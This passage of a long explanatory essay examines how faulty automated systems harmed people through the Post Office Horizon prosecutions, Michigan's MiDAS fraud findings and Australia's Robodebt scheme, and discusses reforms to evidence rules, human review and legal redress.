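The Post Office learned early on that an expert with access to records could find faults in Horizon. When it sued Julie Wolstenholme, who ran a branch in Cleveleys, Lancashire, the two sides jointly instructed a computer expert, Jason Coyne. He read the records of her helpline calls, found that most concerned system faults, and concluded in 2003 that the technology in her branch was defective. The Post Office settled with her confidentially, so there was no judgment for later sub-postmasters to cite.

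Lee Castleton, from Bridlington in Yorkshire, disputed a shortfall of about £26,000 and represented himself in the High Court. The judge treated the accounts he had signed as binding unless he could show they were wrong. He couldn't, and in 2007 he lost and became liable for the Post Office's costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him. The Post Office spent far more than the disputed sum because it also wanted to defend Horizon and discourage other challenges. It had settled another case in which the expert report was unfavourable to it, but fought Castleton, who had no expert, as one would expect from Galanter's account of repeat players.

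Seema Misra had more help than Castleton, including a defence lawyer and an expert. She ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, where auditors found a shortfall of more than £74,000 in January 2008. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and went on trial in October 2010. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, had asked for

- access to a part of the system where errors seemed to be reproducible;
- access to the office that reconciled branch accounts and issued corrections;
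- the Known Error Log, along with records of changes and new releases, to see what Fujitsu had needed to fix.

The defence never got the log. Its lawyers argued more than once that the trial could not be fair without proper disclosure, but the judges let the case continue. Without the log, McLachlan could suggest ways Horizon might have failed but could not show that it had. The prosecution called a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, who knew the system far better than McLachlan did. The jury convicted Misra after the trial judge reminded them that there was no direct evidence of her taking any money and asked whether they accepted that Horizon was tried and tested.

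Three days before the trial began, the Post Office's criminal lawyers received a report by Jenkins about a bug that caused receipts and payments not to match in dozens of branches. The bug is the first entry in the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019). It arose in the 2010 version of Horizon, so it could not have caused losses at West Byfleet before 2008. But nobody disclosed it to the defence, who could have used it to answer the claim that Horizon was robust.

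The judge sentenced Misra to fifteen months in prison. Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords that she was eight weeks pregnant and that it was her son's tenth birthday (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill*). After the verdict, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would dissuade others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

Many defendants never had a trial. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. Her plea, like Francisco Arteaga's in New Jersey, meant there was no trial at which a court might have tested the evidence.

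### Bates v Post Office

Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster from north Wales, organised the group that finally obtained the log. The High Court made a group litigation order in March 2017, which let the claims proceed together. The claimants could not have paid for the litigation themselves, so Therium, a litigation funder, paid for it in return for a share of any money they won.

A single claimant with a £30,000 shortfall would be foolish to spend millions on examining a national computer system, but an investor might spend that much for 555 claimants. The funding also let the claimants stay in the case. In March 2019 they won the first main trial, which was about their contracts. Later that month, during the second trial, which was about Horizon, the Post Office asked the judge, Peter Fraser, to withdraw for apparent bias. He refused, but the application disrupted the trial until June,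 and a self-represented litigant would have struggled to continue through that disruption.

The claimants' expert was Jason Coyne, who had examined the Cleveleys branch sixteen years earlier. The Post Office first questioned whether the Known Error Log existed, then argued that it was irrelevant and belonged to Fujitsu, and eventually disclosed thousands of entries. Fujitsu found thousands of earlier versions only after the trial had ended. Both sides had experts working from the same records, which left them less to dispute. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reports that they agreed on several of the technical questions before the trial.

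In his judgment of 16 December 2019, Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. He described the version in use from 2000 to 2010 as "not remotely robust", the next as slightly more robust, and the version from 2017 as more robust again. Every loss alleged against Castleton and Misra arose while the first version was in use. Fraser also sent papers to the Director of Public Prosecutions because he was concerned about evidence that Fujitsu employees had given in earlier cases.

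### What the claimants kept

The Post Office had settled five days before the judgment, for £57.75 million including costs. The judge published his findings anyway because he had already written them. If the parties had settled before the trial, as the Post Office and Wolstenholme did, the case would have produced no public findings about Horizon.

Legal and funding costs took about £46 million of the settlement. That left roughly £12 million, or a little over £21,000 for each claimant, compared with about £104,000 before costs. Some claimants had lost homes and businesses worth many times more. The government later set up a further compensation scheme for the claimants, partly because they had exposed the faults but the settlement had left them worse off than many who had waited.

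A funder has to expect a profit, so this remedy is available only for large or numerous money claims against a solvent defendant. No funder would have paid for Misra's defence in 2010, because an acquittal produces no money to share. The 10,000 people from whom the imaginary benefits agency wrongly collected $400 each would have a combined claim of $4 million, far less than the cost of *Bates*. They would need a cheaper case, a public body willing to bring it, or lawyers working for free.

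In April 2021, after the civil case had produced the evidence, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's and Hamilton's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Misra's barristers, Paul Marshall and Flora Page, worked free of charge. Appeals were slow, however, and many people did not want to return to court, so in 2024 Parliament took the extraordinary step of quashing a whole class of convictions by statute, accepting that this might clear some guilty people. More than 900 sub-postmasters had been wrongly convicted, according to Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*.

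By 23 October 2025, the Ministry of Justice had assessed 1,002 cases under the 2024 Act, identified 611 people whose convictions the Act had quashed, and written to 574 of them (Davies-Jones, 2026, *Letter from the Minister for Victims*). In February 2026, Lord Beamish told the Lords about a woman in Northumberland who had just received her letter. She had been prosecuted in 1998, and people in her village still thought of her as a thief.

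### Reforming the English presumption

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. It wanted any change to apply only to evidence that software, including AI, generates, not to evidence that a device merely captures or records. The change would therefore cover Horizon's balances but not ordinary camera footage.

Chakrabarti and three other peers then proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. She withdrew it on 11 February 2026, saying the minister had hinted at a possible solution, and the presumption stayed in force. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that another minister, Lord Stockwood, spoke of work to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion".

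Successive governments have objected that nearly every criminal case now involves a computer, so requiring proof that each one worked would delay the courts. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports that the ministry repeated this concern in 2025. Baroness Kidron replied in the Lords that if computer evidence is everywhere, it is even more important that the law can test it. She is right about the principle, but requiring proof in every case would still cause delay. A shoplifting case may involve a till, a camera, a phone and a police database, and usually nobody disputes their records.

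The old rule kept costs down by requiring very little proof. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a store detective who knew the shop's tills could vouch for them, and that prosecutors would rarely need an expert. If section 69 had still applied in 2010, the Post Office could have called Jenkins to say that Horizon worked, which is roughly what it did. If Beamish gave the right year for the Northumberland prosecution, the old rule was in force then and did not save her. Restoring it word for word would give defendants a useful argument but might change few verdicts.

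A narrower rule could apply only when a defendant disputes computer evidence that is the sole or determinative evidence in a case, which is the kind that concerned the minister, according to Chakrabarti. The prosecution would have to produce the fault log, the record of changes and any similar complaints before relying on the output. The rule would not apply to the shoplifting case, but it would have covered Misra, who faced a theft charge with no direct evidence that she took the money.

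The ministry has also warned that a new presumption would not stop parties from deliberately withholding evidence, Dillon reports. The Post Office already had a duty to disclose material that undermined its case, and it broke that duty. But putting the burden on the prosecution would change what happens when records are missing. Under the presumption, Misra lost because she couldn't obtain the log. If the prosecution had needed the log to use Horizon's figures, the Post Office would have lost its case by withholding it.

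### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

American federal courts have considered a similar problem with AI. Rule 702 requires an expert witness to show that her methods are reliable, but that requirement may not apply when a police officer or technician presents a program's output without knowing how the program works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". Its proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability standard to such output.

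The committee received 59 written comments by February 2026. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Others feared the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who advised the committee, answered that courts can already admit such evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

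The committee revised the draft in May. The side offering AI output would have to show that it

- helps the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

This would normally require an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to receive reasonable notice.

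The Justice Department said it would prefer no rule because the problem had not yet appeared in court. Federal public defenders said they were already seeing it. One defender, Nicole Owens, distinguished a program that copies a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from an AI tool that infers relationships from them. Both sides may be describing their experience accurately, since a defence lawyer has more reason than a prosecutor to notice that nobody has explained the software.

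The committee did not recommend adopting the revised draft. It put the subject on the agenda for a meeting with technical experts and litigators. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from the civil litigation group LCJ, gives the meeting date as October 2026. Before that meeting, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

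Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead treat AI statements as hearsay, according to Solum's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Under his proposal, a witness generally could not repeat what ChatGPT told her, just as she generally cannot repeat what another person told her, unless an exception applied. The committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin answers that the existing framework is well suited to separating acceptable AI statements from unacceptable ones. His approach also has a practical advantage, because trial lawyers already know when to object to hearsay.

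Rule 707 would probably not have helped the sub-postmasters. The revised draft covers only AI, which it defines as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The output must also be something that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. An accounting balance does not obviously meet either condition. The rule also applies only to evidence presented at trial, so it would do little about a face match that police use only to find a suspect.

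### A reliability hearing without an expert

Where such a rule applied, it would somewhat help a defendant who has a lawyer but no expert. The prosecution would have to bring a witness who understands the system, and a competent lawyer could ask that witness for error rates, fault records and independent tests. Under the draft note to Rule 707, judges should consider whether the opponent has received enough information about how the system works, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. A lawyer could raise both points without technical training.

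The rule would help a person without a lawyer much less, because American judges usually exclude evidence only when somebody objects. She would need to know that the rule existed and recognise a weak answer from an engineer. Misra's trial suggests that even having an expert may not be enough. McLachlan was well qualified, but Jenkins had the records, and a hearing between the two in 2010 would probably have ended in Horizon's favour. General error rates could also mislead the judge, since a system that is right in 99.5% of branches would look very good at such a hearing.

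Somebody therefore has to pay for experts and give them access. American federal courts can fund an expert for a criminal defendant who can't afford one, but civil litigants usually don't get this help. Probable Futures, a university research project on AI in policing, told the British ministry that it should ensure specialist expertise in software engineering as well as shift the burden to prosecutors and developers. The Cleveleys case offers a cheap model, in which one neutral expert read one branch's helpline records and found the problem in 2003, seven years before Misra's trial. The same arrangement could work in other disputes if the organisation relying on the software paid the expert and the court published the report even when the parties settled.

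## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency could decide that someone had committed fraud without going to court, whereas the Post Office had to persuade a court before it could punish a sub-postmaster. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to flag suspicious benefit claims, issue fraud findings and collect the money plus a large penalty. Many people learned of the finding only after the appeal deadline had passed. The state later reviewed more than 60,000 findings that nobody had appealed, so in this case we can see how many errors survived because the affected person did not respond.

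### Silence as proof of fraud

In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), U.S. District Judge David Lawson of the Eastern District of Michigan wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency supplied and a contractor coded. It compared claimants' reports with employers' records and flagged any discrepancy.

Some of the discrepancies were created by the way the agency averaged wages. Employers often reported pay by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency spread a quarter's pay evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives her $500 for every week, so she appears to have hidden eight weeks of work. In Khadija Cole's case, the agency recorded wages of $733.45 for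 each of 13 weeks in 2014. The plaintiffs in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2019) alleged that MiDAS found fraud whenever somebody had earned money in a quarter but reported no income for a week in that quarter.

After flagging a claimant, MiDAS sent her a multiple-choice questionnaire, which she had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If she missed the deadline, the system's logic tree required a finding that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding, even if she also said she had not meant to give false information. InsuranceNewsNet's *Ruling awaited on class-action suit against UI Agency* reports that state auditors found fraud decisions based on innocuous questions, such as whether a person had applied for benefits because she needed the money. Fraud requires intent, and Lawson noted that MiDAS had no programming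 to determine it.

The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, so a person accused of receiving $1,000 too much could owe $5,000 plus interest. A defendant who doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit usually loses the sum the creditor asked for, but a Michigan claimant who didn't respond could owe five times the alleged overpayment. As in Australia's later Robodebt scheme, claimants had to disprove a debt that the agency had not properly established.

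CSG, the agency's consultant, encouraged it to overcome staff's reluctance to find fraud and to remove questionnaire answers that led to innocent explanations, such as a mistake. CSG also recommended telling claimants about the evidence and the possible penalty, and having an examiner review the system's recommendations. But the agency's new questionnaire gave no facts about the allegation and didn't warn claimants that failing to reply would count as fraud.

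### Kristen Mendyk's wages and tax refunds

Kristen Mendyk received unemployment benefits from July 2011 to March 2012. An employer disputed her claim, and in November 2013, a month after the MiDAS software launched, the agency mailed a questionnaire to the address she had given, but she had moved. It sent three fraud findings to the same address over the next ten weeks. An employee had opened the cases, but according to the log, the software changed each one from "pending adjudication" to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness who reviewed the file still concluded that an examiner had made the decisions.

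By February 2014 the bill was $32,748, including $22,702 in penalties. Between May 2014 and July 2016, the agency took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages. It reconsidered her case in October 2016, but the letter with the new decision came back undeliverable. She filed for bankruptcy that December, and the agency opposed her. In April 2017 she signed a consent judgment admitting fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70.

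Mendyk conceded that she had reported her wages incorrectly, which she said was a mistake, and that she was responsible for keeping her address current. She may well have owed much of the $9,355 in benefits that the agency wanted back. But about 70% of the total bill depended on whether she had meant to deceive, and the agency started taking her money before anyone there had heard her explanation.

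### Notices, deadlines and hearings

The agency posted many notices only to online accounts. Teddy Broe, who had collected benefits in 2013, did not see a July 2014 finding because he had stopped using his account when his benefits ended. Patti Jo Cahoo received a generic email asking her to check her account, but she was no longer claiming benefits and had been deleting the agency's messages. She learned from a credit report that she owed more than $34,000. Michelle Davison, who had chosen ordinary mail, gave the agency her new address by telephone, but it never resent the questionnaire it had sent to her old one.

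A claimant who opened the notices found two documents with the same title and form number but different contents. The notices gave a reason for the overpayment but not for the agency's belief that she had lied. She had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause.

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who protested on time through its website. The hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which intercepted his tax refund in June 2015 without having resolved the protest. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later, the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it then returned his money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

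The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, FOX 17 (2016) reports. A person who represented claimants told the station that people took time off work and travelled to hearings, only to learn on arrival that their case had been dismissed. This burden would discourage anyone with a small sum at stake, but a person who knew she faced a $20,000 bill had good reason to fight it. The burden therefore can't explain most of the failures to appeal, and poor notice is a better explanation.

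### How many findings were wrong

The best-known error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from the state's first review, which covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and reversed 20,965 of them, according to the Associated Press (2017). The computer alone had decided the cases in this review, so the figure doesn't apply to everyone MiDAS flagged. The agency then reviewed cases in which staff had played some part. The final results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

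| Who made the original finding | Findings without an appeal | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| An investigator, after a computer flag | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The computer-only group had nearly doubled since the first review, and the announcement does not explain why. If the group includes the original 22,427 cases, the agency reversed about 74% of the added cases.

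In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had not intended fraud but had received benefits they were not entitled to, so some still owed money after a reversal. Others had not been overpaid. The standard of proof also changed. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, attributed 72% of reversals in the staff-assisted group to averaged wages. The US Department of Labor had disallowed that method, so reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. A few dishonest claimants probably benefited, but the burden of proof should work that way in a fraud case. The 93% therefore includes some cases the agency could not prove as well as cases it got wrong.

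The number of people wrongly accused is also easy to overstate. The agency used a figure of about 40,000 for everyone whose case was under review, but the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives it as the number of people MiDAS wrongly accused. The agency's final count of people under review was 49,910, and it upheld 30% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Most people whose findings were reversed had not yet paid anything. After the first 20,965 reversals, the state had repaid $5.4 million to 2,571 people. For many of the others, the harm came from the debt itself. Three of the five plaintiffs in *Cahoo* listed that debt when they filed for bankruptcy.

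Appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, about 7% of the total. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the errors that the state eventually acknowledged, leaving the review to correct the rest.

Michigan's figures allow a rare comparison between fraud findings that were appealed and those that were not. State auditors found that judges had affirmed 8% of the computer's fraud findings on appeal, reversed or dismissed 64% and sent 22% back to the agency, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*. Among people who had not appealed, the agency later upheld 15% of the computer-only findings. The low share affirmed on appeal somewhat exaggerated the problem, as one would expect if people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but it correctly suggested that most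 findings against people who had not appealed would not be upheld either.

### Pressure for a review

The first warnings came from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice went "unheeded". In August 2015 the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, switched off automatic fraud decisions after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often, but this left earlier findings in place.

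In September 2015 a federal official told her that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. According to a 2021 opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the Department of Labor formally found a violation that November. Meanwhile, local journalists were finding people who had been fined for fraud they had not committed. FOX 17 had reported such cases for a year by the time the state auditor criticised the agency's notices in April 2016.

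Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, used the auditor's appeal figures to demand a review of every case. The governor's office said state law barred it from reopening cases more than a year old. According to Michigan Public (2016), Levin replied that the Department of Labor had told his office the limit did not apply to cases that had broken federal rules. The few appeals therefore helped the many people who had not appealed, by giving Levin and the auditor evidence that the findings were unreliable.

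The United Auto Workers union, the non-profit Sugar Law Center and several accused people brought a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). Some people still needed individual help after the mass review. In 2018 a University of Michigan law clinic protested 2014 findings against a woman named Scott, who said she had never received them. The agency had refused to change its decision in the review, and it rejected the protest as too late, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals (2022).

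### Zynda, Bauserman and the money

The *Zynda* settlement of February 2017 committed the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to review the automated findings and suspend collection on them. It also put into writing several practices the agency said it had followed since 2015. Trained staff would decide fraud cases, notices would go by mail as well as email, employers would break down wages by week, and the agency would not collect while an appeal was pending. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists these terms. Michigan later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. By August 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million.

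Bauserman and Broe sought damages in a class action, since a refund does not compensate someone for a missed rent payment or a bankruptcy. The state argued for years that they had sued too late and could not claim damages anyway. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from the seizure of property, not from the earlier notice. This allowed the case to continue, but the class could include only people who first had money taken on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. The people MiDAS had harmed first were therefore the least likely to qualify. Mendyk, for example, whose money the agency began taking in May 2014, would have missed the cut-off by ten months.

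In July 2022 the same court held by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for this kind of violation of Michigan's constitution. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that a judge approved it on 29 January 2024, with payment expected before April. Bridge Michigan put the class at about 3,200 people and quoted their lawyer as saying that all of them would receive more than they had lost. This was a much better result than the Horizon claimants got from their settlement, but it came almost nine years after the state seized Bauserman's refund and covered roughly one in sixteen of the people with fraud cases.

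The federal suit by Mendyk, Cahoo and others achieved less. The district court refused to let it proceed as a class action. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, because no earlier case had clearly established that procedures like these were unlawful. The judges stressed that the agency had sent questionnaires and notices, and offered several levels of appeal, before it took anything from these plaintiffs. They did not decide whether the notices were constitutional, and the dispute over whether the notices had arrived was outside the appeal.

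### Human review, notice and advocates

Human review seems to have helped, since the agency reversed 44% of findings that involved an investigator, compared with 85% of those made by the computer alone. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the cases. But a 44% error rate is still very high, because staff could apply the same logic trees as the computer, including the rule that silence meant fraud, and they worked from the same averaged wages. CSG's proposal had a further weakness, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the computer but not to agree with it. Human review is a useful safeguard only if the reviewer has evidence about intent and can reject an accusation as easily as confirm it.

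Mailed notices would probably have reached Broe, but not Mendyk or Davison, who had moved. The agency had other ways to find them. It was garnishing Mendyk's wages for much of the time that its letters to her were coming back, so it knew who employed her. It could have sent a notice through her employer, or at least asked the employer for her current address. A sensible rule would bar an agency from collecting from someone until it has some evidence that she received the notice.

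The promise not to collect during an appeal would have protected Bauserman, but a safeguard that starts with an appeal does not help claimants in the roughly 93% of cases without one. A better safeguard would require evidence of intent before any penalty, whether or not the claimant replies. The agency could still recover a documented overpayment from someone who ignored its letters, but without evidence of intent it could not add penalties that multiply the debt by five.

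State-funded advocates could obtain weekly wage records, explain the difference between a mistake and fraud, and attend the hearing. But if they waited for claimants to call, they would mostly help people who already knew about the accusation. The agency could send every proposed fraud finding to an advocate on the day it writes to the claimant. At a hypothetical $200 a case, this would have cost about $12.6 million for all 62,784 unappealed findings, less than the *Bauserman* settlement. Even an advocate who couldn't reach the claimant could have told the agency that average wages are not evidence of what the claimant earned in a particular week.

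### The replacement for MiDAS

Michigan kept MiDAS after the scandal but ended its automatic fraud decisions. Bridge Michigan reported in 2021 that the system was still flagging issues that delayed or invalidated claims during the pandemic. The agency also made the opposite error, paying more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, according to a state audit covered in WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). Such losses are a legitimate reason to automate the search for fraud, as long as a flag only starts an investigation. The agency handled some pandemic debts more carefully than it had handled MiDAS findings. It halted collection while it dealt with protests and appeals, and it waived repayment in more than 76,000 cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023).

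Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023) reported that a replacement system built by the consulting firm Deloitte would cost $78 million over ten years and be fully in place by 2025. The new system, MiUI, instead went live on 9 November 2026, after the agency closed its offices, website and phone lines for a week to move records across. In October, Michigan had sued the federal government for cancelling money meant for improvements to the state's unemployment system, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Sues Trump Administration for Terminating Funding for Unemployment Insurance System* (2026).

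Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that state officials want MiUI to automate standard procedures so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims. Whether suspected fraud counts as complicated will matter a great deal to claimants. The system has been running for less than a month, and no figures on the accuracy of its decisions have appeared. The MiDAS review showed that appeals alone would be a poor source for such figures. Each year, the agency could instead have independent reviewers check 400 randomly selected unappealed fraud findings by contacting the claimants and obtaining weekly wage records. That would measure the error rate to within about five percentage points, for a tiny fraction of what the new system cost.

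## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the rulings that did not stop it

Australia's government spread people's yearly income evenly across the year, as Michigan had spread a quarter's wages over 13 weeks. Between July 2015 and November 2019, it used the results to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved the latest compensation. Few people in Michigan appealed in time, but hundreds of people in Australia took their debts to an independent tribunal and won. Many won because the tribunal rejected the calculation itself, but the government kept using it.

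### A year's income in 26 equal parts

People on benefits reported their income every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's welfare office, and by law each fortnight's payment depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office's income figures covered much longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the tax figure evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

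Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which the system averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Suppose also, simplifying the real rules, that her benefit was A$550 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100. The system would calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights and bill her A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

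Another woman with the same tax record might have worked only while she was on benefits and hidden all her earnings. She would get the same demand for A$5,850, although she owed A$7,150. Nobody could tell the two women apart from an annual total, so better arithmetic could not have fixed the method. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have irregular ones. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

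Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records prompted an officer to look at the file. Under the scheme, the mismatch became a debt unless the person explained it. The first woman would have needed to show when in the year she had earned her money, usually with payslips or bank statements. Some debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a person could get a letter in 2017 about a café job she had left six years earlier. In 2016 Parliament had removed a six-year limit on recovering such debts. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) recommended restoring the limit, on the grounds that there was no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors.

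The average demand was about A$4,070. The government took money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people, nearly nine in ten of those it pursued.

### Tribunal wins that stayed private

A person who disputed a debt could ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the government's decision with its own. The first of the tribunal's two tiers was quick and informal, and the department that ran Centrelink normally did not attend. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving tribunal member, gave the first of five decisions explaining why averaged debts were unlawful, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

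Other members agreed with him. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports 431 tribunal cases that rejected averaging and 114 that accepted it. The minister gave the first figure as 424, according to the department's transcript. By the newspaper's count, the tribunal rejected averaging in 79% of these cases. The objection was to the method, so it applied equally to people who had not appealed, although an overturn rate is normally a poor guide to unchallenged decisions. The tribunal ruled on averaging in about one case for every 800 people with a Robodebt.

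The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so the next person with an averaged debt could not find the ruling that would have won her case. People who had won had no reason to appeal, and most would not have known that their case mattered to others. Only the department could take one of those losses to the second tier, which published decisions. From there the question could have gone to the Federal Court, whose ruling would have bound the government.

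The department never appealed a ruling that a Robodebt was unenforceable. Carney told the inquiry that it had usually "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the decisions, and that not appealing had protected the government from bad publicity. Carney applied for another term on the tribunal in 2017 and was surprised not to get one.

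This is the repeat player's strategy that Galanter described, except that the department did not need to settle. If the 431 debts were of average size and the department had cancelled every one, it would have given up about A$1.8 million, a thousandth of what it was claiming, and could have continued collecting the rest.

Some officials may not have known about the rulings. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read Carney's ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Nobody in her position could have read all of the roughly 13,000 tribunal decisions made each year. But if the rulings against averaging had been spread evenly over the life of the scheme, about two would have arrived each week, and a clerk who recorded the reason for each loss would have seen the pattern within a month or two. The Commission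 recommended that both departments responsible for the scheme set up systems to identify important rulings and bring them to senior officials.

### Legal advice and the Ombudsman's investigation

The government had received the same warning from its own lawyers before Robodebt began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. Policy staff added that averaged debts might be wrong. In February 2015, ministers were briefed that the department had advised that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. The plan was to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that a wider package was supposed to save over five years.

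In 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, also advised the Department of Social Services that income averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice as a draft. The Commission proposed requiring departments to finalise draft legal opinions within three months or record why they had not. This would at least leave a document for someone to find later, although recipients would still have no right to see it.

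An ombudsman can investigate without waiting for an appeal, so the office could plausibly substitute for the missing opponent. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints against federal agencies, opened an investigation into Robodebt in early 2017. The resulting report, published that April, criticised the scheme's unclear letters and poor help for recipients but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. The government then cited the report in the scheme's defence. An investigation that does not settle the main legal question can therefore leave affected people worse off than no investigation, because the agency can say that an independent body has examined its system.

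Ombudsmen can recommend changes but can't order them, and they depend heavily on the agency for documents. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated the department's dealings with the Ombudsman, among other events (NACC, 2026). The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty on agencies and their staff to do their best to assist the Ombudsman, and a log of all communications during an investigation. It also wanted the Ombudsman to keep the power to refer questions, or recommend their referral, to the tribunal that would replace the old one. If the tribunal had publicly answered such a question about Robodebt in 2017, recipients and their lawyers could have used the answer two years before the scheme ended.

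### Amato and the end of averaging

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, challenged Robodebt in the Federal Court in 2019. Its first client, Madeleine Masterton, sued, and the government then reduced her debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. Its second client, Deanna Amato, had lost her tax refund to a Robodebt. The government recalculated her debt at almost nothing and returned the refund, but she still had a claim for interest on it. In November 2019, in *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government conceded that her averaged debt was invalid, and the court made orders to that effect with both sides' consent.

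A person paying her own lawyers would not fight the federal government over interest on a tax refund, so by the inequality set out earlier, Amato should have taken her refund and dropped the case. Victoria Legal Aid could continue because it wanted a ruling and had other clients with the same kind of debt. It was in effect a repeat player on the recipients' side. When the government removed the dispute from one case, Victoria Legal Aid could bring another.

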